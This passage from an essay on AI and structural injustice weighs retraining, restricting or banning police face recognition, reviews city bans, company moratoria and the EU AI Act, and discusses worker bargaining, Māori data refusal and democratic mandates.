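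Some of the proposals would be harder to fake than others. A company can easily claim to have listened to a community, but it would find it harder to invent the number of applicants rejected by every employer in a city if a regulator collected the data from all of them. Even then, employers could lower that number without reconsidering how they judge applicants. For example, ten employers that shared a model could each add enough random variation to give most applicants an interview somewhere, while keeping a rule that marks down people who stopped work to care for a child.

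## Refusing systems, binding law and organised workers

A company that writes its own power assessment also decides what goes into it. Bans, binding laws and trade unions are harder for a company to co-opt, because they let people outside management say no. Each addresses a different cause of injustice. A ban removes a power that police or companies would otherwise have over people, a law limits what a system's owner may decide alone, and a union tries to correct workers' weak bargaining position. A community that could stop a project would also have some say in its purpose.

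### Three remedies for one police system

Suppose police cameras scan 600,000 passers-by a year in one district, half of them Black. The software falsely matches one in 6,000 Black passers-by and one in 12,000 of the others to a suspect, and correct matches lead to 200 arrests. The city could have the supplier retrain the software on a more balanced set of faces. It could also cut the cameras' use to a fifth of the present level by letting police search only for the most dangerous suspects, or it could ban the cameras. The table assumes that retraining removes the racial gap in false matches and that the restricted cameras still lead to 60 arrests.

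| Remedy | Faces scanned | False alerts, Black people | False alerts, others | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 50 | 25 | 200 |
| Balanced training data | 600,000 | 25 | 25 | 200 |
| Restricted use | 120,000 | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only retraining equalises the error rates while the cameras keep running. But Black passers-by get fewer false alerts under the restriction than under retraining, 10 rather than 25, even though the software would still be twice as likely to flag them by a fairness metric. The city could also combine retraining with the restriction, which would leave five false alerts in each group. Police would lose 140 arrests under the restriction and 200 under the ban, minus any they would have made by other means. None of the remedies changes the reasons police chose this district.

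Supporters of a ban would say that the first column matters most. EFF, an American digital rights group, calls government face recognition an inherent threat to privacy and free expression, so in its view every scan does some harm. When technology companies changed their policies in 2020, EFF rejected both milder remedies, saying that better training data was not an effective solution and that no number of rules would make police use safe. Zajko observed in the same year that work on algorithms in policing, though often critical, mostly proposed improvements to the existing system, and that arguments for abolition came largely from outside data science.

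### What happened to the city bans

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. The law did not stop companies or individuals from using it (Fortune, 2019). An aide to the supervisor who championed the bill told the ABA Journal that the technology had a dangerous chilling effect on society, and cited its errors with women and people with darker skin, the problem that Gender Shades had measured. Supporters therefore combined a narrow argument about accuracy with a broader one about harm to society. A local group, Stop Crime SF, agreed that the technology needed regulation but preferred a moratorium to a ban.

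That choice matters because a moratorium ends unless someone renews it. California temporarily banned face recognition in police body cameras, but the state senate failed to make the ban permanent, which left it to expire at the end of 2022, according to CPO Magazine.

About 18 cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more did in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Portland's 2020 ban went furthest, covering private businesses as well as the city government (Kohne and Kocsis, 2020, *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*).

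Some governments loosened their bans on police facial recognition after crime rose and suppliers lobbied harder. Homicide reports in New Orleans were 67 per cent higher over two years than over the previous two, and the police chief asked the council to lift its ban. Virginia decided to end its prohibition on local police use a year after approving it, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) reported. In July 2022 New Orleans replaced its ban with permission to use the technology in criminal investigations, subject to "guardrails", according to *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, a trade group that welcomed the change.

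New Orleans therefore tried two of the three remedies in turn, but face recognition fell short of the police's hopes and officers reportedly broke the council's rules on it. Officers used the technology 13 times in the first nine months. Biometric Update reported that it suggested an identity in five cases, that two of these were bad matches, and that police made no arrests. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that officers had also received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras for two years, although the council had allowed only searches for particular suspects.

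Police have also found ways round outright bans. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, thought officers could still use facial recognition results from other agencies and from businesses, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said the city's law had no such exception. San Francisco's police asked other agencies to run at least five searches, none of them successful, and police in Austin made 13 such requests, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them*. These are small numbers for large cities, so the bans probably prevented much more use than they missed.

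San Francisco's ban survives in 2026 in a weaker form. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which expanded police powers and removed limits on camera networks and drones. In 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), Brian Hofer of the campaign group Secure Justice says the group is suing the city for violating what remains of the ban. Boston and Portland do not appear to have repealed theirs, and the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) still cites all three cities as leading examples of restraint.

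### The company moratoria of 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three technology companies withdrew from the police market for face recognition within four days. IBM said it would stop selling the technology for the foreseeable future and called on Congress to reform policing. Amazon then barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year to give Congress time to write rules (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020).

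Congress passed no such law that year, and in 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely without giving a reason. A campaigner at European Digital Rights told Verdict that people could not rely on the "goodwill" of corporations to protect them. But these pledges have lasted longer than several of the laws. Microsoft's service terms still prohibit use by or for American police departments.

The pledges cover less than the headlines suggested. After it emerged that the FBI had access to Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the moratorium applied to police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that there was no evidence the FBI was breaking it. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to British law enforcement, which Amazon denies, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on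 cops' use of Rekognition*. Microsoft's rule applies only to police in the United States. IBM later signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office that included face matching, and argued that this differed from the general-purpose product it had given up.

Other suppliers also stayed in the market without making such a pledge, including NEC, whose software the Metropolitan Police use, and Clearview AI, which sells American police access to billions of photographs taken from the internet. When one company refuses to sell, police can still buy from another, so only a law can deny them all such products.

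### Whether bans let criminals go free

The main objection to bans is that they give up benefits. Kim and Joo tested this with clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that police close, usually by arresting and charging someone. They found that the rates fell significantly after full bans, by similar amounts across races and sexes. They conclude that this challenges assumptions about biased technology.

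The fall is hard to attribute to the bans. Most of the cities acted in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic, the protests, rising homicide and police resignations could all have lowered clearance rates. A ban also can't lower clearance rates much where police rarely used the technology. Police in New Orleans used it 13 times in nine months, or about 17 times a year. If a force with 10,000 crimes a year made 17 searches, and every one solved a case that would otherwise have stayed open, its clearance rate would rise by only 0.17 percentage points.

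The equal fall across groups does not show that the technology was unbiased either. An arrest can clear a case even if police have the wrong person, so clearance rates do not measure the harm critics of biased software complain about.

In a student thesis, Gao compared crime trends with those in Milwaukee and found no correlation between police use of face recognition and most of the crimes examined, including homicide, robbery and assault. This does not contradict Kim and Joo, because a tool can help detectives solve crimes without deterring crime.

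Neither study is much evidence about London, where police use the cameras far more. The Met arrests hundreds of people with them each year, some of whom would probably have stayed free under a ban. Someone who favours a ban there has to argue that these arrests do not justify scanning millions of faces, since it is implausible that the cameras achieve nothing.

### Prohibitions and paperwork in the EU's AI Act

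The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some AI systems and regulates others. Article 5 originally prohibited eight practices, and those bans have applied since February 2025. The prohibited practices include building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which is Clearview's method, and using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. A prohibited system remains illegal even if it scores well on a fairness test. The Act classifies many systems used in hiring, lending and policing as high-risk. Companies may sell these if they manage the risks, document the system, check the training data and allow for human oversight.

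Managers at a call centre, for example, may not use software that infers from employees' voices whether they are angry, however accurate it is. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that this ban is meant to address the imbalance of power at work. The same managers may use software to decide whom to promote, because that use is high-risk but not prohibited. They may apparently also infer anger from the wording of staff emails, since the ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as voices and faces.

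The ban on live face recognition by police is closer to the middle remedy in the table. Police may still use the technology to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in urgent cases police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. The ban does not apply in Britain, which is outside the EU, and the Met's regular deployments in Croydon would not meet these conditions because nobody outside the force has to authorise each one.

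The Act requires information and procedures for most high-risk systems. Under Article 27, a public body must describe how it will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what could harm them and how they can complain. The same duty applies to private firms that provide public services and to users of certain credit and insurance systems, but not to an ordinary company screening job applicants. The public body must send the results of this assessment to a regulator, but the article does not require it to consult the people affected or to drop the system if the results are bad.

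Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules on artificial intelligence*. Legislators said they postponed the duties because both the technical standards and the national authorities responsible for enforcement were late.

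The delay suggests that measurable duties are not always easier to enforce. The court overseeing Meta could use a 10 per cent limit because the parties had already agreed on how to calculate it. A general duty to avoid bias needs someone to write the standard first, and until then companies can reasonably say that they don't know what to do. The bans needed no such standards and took effect on time.

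The 2026 regulation also lets companies keep selling a high-risk model that was on the market before the deadline, with no new duties, unless they significantly change its design. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and stay exempt for years. The regulation allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to look for bias, but states that this permission does not oblige them to do so.

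The same regulation added two prohibitions, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Both were due to come into force on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Even these prohibitions can depend on how well engineers do their work, because a general image generator breaks them if it predictably produces such material and its maker has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filters.

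### What the law leaves to other laws

The high-risk duties largely repeat the themes of the guidelines. The European Union lists the risks they address as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The bans go further, forbidding certain kinds of social scoring and systems that exploit people's poverty or disability to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. The European Commission's first draft did not ban emotion recognition, scraped face databases or predictions about individual offenders, but the final text banned all three, with exceptions. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), campaign groups played an important part in protecting fundamental rights during the negotiations.

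Those exceptions leave much structural injustice unaddressed. Police are still allowed to predict which neighbourhoods will have crime, so the complaint that crime data reflect past policing still applies. A reoffending score like COMPAS would probably count as high-risk if it supported a human assessment based on facts about a crime.

The AI Act contains almost nothing on ownership, data workers' pay or market concentration. It places extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models because of the risks they pose, not their owners' market power. It comes closest to addressing concentration by giving smaller firms some relief, which the 2026 regulation extended to slightly larger ones. This relief partly answers the worry that compliance costs favour the biggest companies.

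A defender of the Act can say that other laws deal with these subjects. The EU's Digital Markets Act restrains the largest platforms. A directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, makes it easier for people who work through apps and websites to claim employee rights. It could help someone labelling images in Spain but not someone doing the same job in Kenya. A third law, on human rights in supply chains, could cover contractors abroad, but legislators have narrowed and delayed it.

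### Workers who bargain over AI

Cole and colleagues argue that AI ethics treats people as citizens and consumers but seldom as workers. They blame the field's liberal assumptions. Most guidelines take for granted private ownership and existing relations between employers and staff, so they discuss individual rights such as privacy rather than collective control over how people work.

The AI Act partly fits this description. Under Article 26, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but do not need their agreement. Recital 92, part of the Act's preamble, leaves stronger national rules in place. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the consent of the works council, the staff's elected body, before introducing technology that can monitor employees. If the two cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides. In January 2024, however, a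 court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT, because employees used it through their own accounts and the employer could not see the data.

Workers without such a law have to rely on bargaining. American film and television writers won one of the clearest victories in 2023, after a 148-day strike. Under their contract, studios could not credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and had to disclose whether any material they gave writers was AI-generated. The contract didn't settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The strike worked because production depended on about 11,500 writers whom the studios could not easily replace.

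Data workers have less leverage because a contractor can move the work to another firm or country. In January 2023, people who rated search results and adverts for Google through a contractor won a rise from about $10 an hour to as much as $14.50 after campaigning with the Alphabet Workers Union. But in 2025, Wired reported that another Google contractor had dismissed more than 200 raters of AI answers during a dispute over pay and conditions.

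In Kenya, Sama closed its Facebook moderation centre in 2023, after a former moderator had sued it and Meta over working conditions. Many of the moderators who lost their jobs sued as well. That May, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. Meta argued that it did not employ the moderators, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that it could face the lawsuits there. The ruling did not itself raise moderators' pay, but outsourcing protects a company much less if courts in the contractor's country will hear claims against it.

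Engineers and other direct employees are much harder to replace, but their attempts to control what companies do with their products have had mixed results. The protests at Google in 2018 led to a pledge on weapons that the company later dropped. Amazon staff began pressing the company to scale back Rekognition the same year, but The Verge reports that it defended the product until the much larger public protests of 2020. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Microsoft also dismissed several protesters, but in September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls.

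Employees seem to succeed mainly when there is also outside pressure, so it is hard to say how much they achieved alone. They also have their own interests. A union of engineers may care about the people its members' products are used on, but those people cannot vote in its elections.

### Consultation and the right to stop a project

People affected by a system can be consulted about it or have the right to stop it. In a consultation, they give their views and someone else decides. If residents of Croydon told the police that they objected to cameras, the police could still install them. If the residents had a right to stop the project, the police would need their agreement. That right changes who holds power, while consultation may only give those who already hold it better information.

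Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster owned by five tribes in northern New Zealand, shows what a right to refuse can achieve. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days, and used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. When an American company offered to pay for Māori speech data, Te Hiku refused, because it wanted Māori to decide what anyone built with their language and to share in the benefits. It licenses its data only for uses it considers beneficial to Māori.

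The refusal worked because Te Hiku held the recordings, but Te Hiku could not control Māori speech elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on audio from the internet, including more than 1,300 hours in Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked the speakers for permission. People whom police scan in the street are in a still weaker position, because they can refuse only by staying away.

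### Who speaks for the people affected

San Francisco tested the claim that more democracy would mean less surveillance. Supervisors banned face recognition by a large majority in 2019, but in 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which removed many of the limits on police technology. 48 Hills points out that a cryptocurrency billionaire, Chris Larsen, helped fund both the measure and the police department's new surveillance centre. Money may well have affected the result, but campaigners who asked for public control cannot dismiss every vote they lose.

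Remedies that redistribute opportunities face the same difficulty. In November 2020, months after the Floyd protests, Californians rejected a proposal to bring back affirmative action in public universities, jobs and contracts by 57 per cent to 43. A designer who adjusted a state university's admissions software to have the same effect as affirmative action would override that vote. The objection from democratic mandate is that philosophers, engineers and campaigners were not elected to impose their view of justice, even if it is right.

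The objection is strongest against experts who build their own idea of justice into a system without telling anyone, and much weaker against those who argue publicly for a change and leave the decision to a legislature. It also doesn't show that a majority may do as it likes. If live face recognition violates people's rights, it still does so after a vote in favour, which is why courts in many countries can overrule legislatures. The High Court could have ruled against the Met even if most Londoners had supported the cameras.

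Majorities and affected groups can also disagree. In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 39 per cent of the public were concerned about police face recognition, compared with 57 per cent of Black respondents. A national vote would probably favour the cameras, while a vote among Black Londoners might be much closer. But people can be concerned without wanting a ban, and some of the worried respondents may also want the arrests. Neither the police nor the campaigners can decide that for residents, but the council could ask people in Thornton Heath before the next deployment.
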